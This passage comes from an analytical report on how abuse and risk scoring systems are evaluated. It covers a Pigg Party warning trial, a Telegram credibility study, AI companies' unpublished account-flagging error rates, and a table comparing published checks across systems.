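The model predicted violations on the following day with an AUROC of 0.87. The system calculated a player's risk score by adding up probabilities across the player's relationships, with a threshold of 0.95. The paper is unclear about whether this threshold applied to each probability or to the total, but 0.95 was the 99.9th percentile and the median score was 0.32. Every day the system selected up to 100 players at the highest risk of breaking the rules and 100 at the highest risk of becoming targets.

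The operator set the threshold this high to disturb as few people as possible, and it probably misses most offenders. If the scores of offenders and other players both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.87 would put only about 7% of offenders above the 99.9th percentile.

Selected players received a message saying that they played like people who had been in trouble, along with a reminder of the rules. Takano and colleagues also selected high-risk players in a control group, who received no message. Each group contained about 12,800 selected players over the whole trial.

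Players with higher scores committed more violations over the next 14 days, so the score predicted later behaviour. In both groups, violations were most common when the system selected a player and then fell quickly. Some of this fall may be due to offenders losing their accounts or quitting, but it suggests that a high score should expire after a few weeks.

Among players with female avatars, those who received a warning committed 22% fewer violations than the unwarned control group in the first two weeks, and 14% fewer in the third month. The warnings had no clear effect on players with male avatars.

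Takano and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, but they examined whether the warnings drove players away. In the two weeks after selection, players with female avatars used the chat functions on 5.4 days if they had received a warning and 5.5 days if they had not. For players with male avatars, the figures were 5.8 and 5.7. Neither difference was statistically significant. A mistaken warning, unlike a mistaken ban, therefore seems to do little harm, at least to how much people use the app.

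The trial's main weakness is that moderators supplied the labels for both the training data and the outcomes, so a predator they never caught counts as harmless. Takano and colleagues assume that such predators behave like the ones who were caught, and suggest using victims' reports in future studies. They did not report the model's accuracy month by month, so the trial provides no evidence about how quickly the model went out of date.

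### The Telegram total

As described earlier, Wang and colleagues estimated how many of 229,276 Telegram messages had low credibility. Their study resembles a deployed service, though it was not one, because they applied a finished model to real messages, sent in 115 channels between January 2024 and November 2025.

Wang and colleagues tested the calibration on messages linking to websites that the model had not seen in training, which shows whether it works for new sources. They did not check it across this period, so the test does not show whether it works for later months. The calibration error varied considerably with the choice of websites, averaging 0.084 over ten random choices with a standard deviation of 0.042.

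The test messages also differed from the messages whose scores were summed. Their labels came from published ratings of the websites the messages linked to, so every test message had a link, while 81% of messages in the full collection had none. Wang and colleagues also left out messages that linked to websites with middling ratings, so they measured calibration only on relatively clear cases.

Wang and colleagues did monitor changes in content. The largest came at the beginning of June 2025, when messages telling people to buy or invest rose to 23.5% of the total, compared with 8.2% in a typical week. Calibration could easily have changed that week too. Some messages in every period link to rated websites, so they could probably have tested the scores on later months separately. Without that test, an increase in the estimated number of unreliable messages could reflect a real increase or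 a change in the model's errors.

### Accounts at AI companies

AI companies have published very little that would allow a similar assessment. No AI company, including OpenAI, whose account system the first section described, appears to have publicly reported in 2025 or 2026 how many harmless accounts such a system flags, how many abusive accounts it misses, or how its accuracy changes over time. It is also unclear whether any of them add up scores as described here, or how often they revise their thresholds.

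The companies may well measure these things privately. They have a good reason not to publish exact thresholds or the signals they use, because abusers would learn how much they can get away with. But publishing an annual false positive rate would hardly help abusers. Monthly counts of banned accounts would not show whether the scores remain reliable, because the counts fall both when abuse declines and when abusers learn to avoid detection.

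### Comparing the published checks

| System | What happens after a high score | Comparison with outcomes | Repeated over time | Errors for harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Email marked as spam | Yes, with mail sorted by volunteers | Nightly for newer rules | Yes, target of 1 in 2,500 |
| Splunk | Analyst investigates | Left to each customer | Left to each customer | One unnamed customer's figure for correct alerts |
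| Roblox's Sentinel | Analyst reviews, may report to authorities | Only for flagged users | Totals for one half-year | None published |
| Pigg Party | Warning | Yes, over the next 14 days | Not reported | No rate, but no measurable loss of activity |
| Telegram study | Nothing | No, only with ratings of linked websites | No | None for users |
| AI companies' account systems | Warning or ban at OpenAI | None found | None found | None found |

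SpamAssassin does best partly because its task is easier. Recipients can usually tell whether an email is spam, and they receive both the spam the filter caught and the spam it missed. Nobody can check a stranger's account this way. SpamAssassin also starts a new total for each email, so its results provide no evidence about errors that build up over hundreds of messages.

Pigg Party is a better model for checking account scores because its control group shows what high-risk users do when the operator does not act on the score. An operator that bans every flagged account can't learn whether those users would have broken the rules. It could find out by leaving a random group of flagged accounts open, while still acting on any actual violation. This is easy to defend if the alternative is a warning message, but it would be much harder for Roblox to justify if the score suggested that a child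 was in danger.
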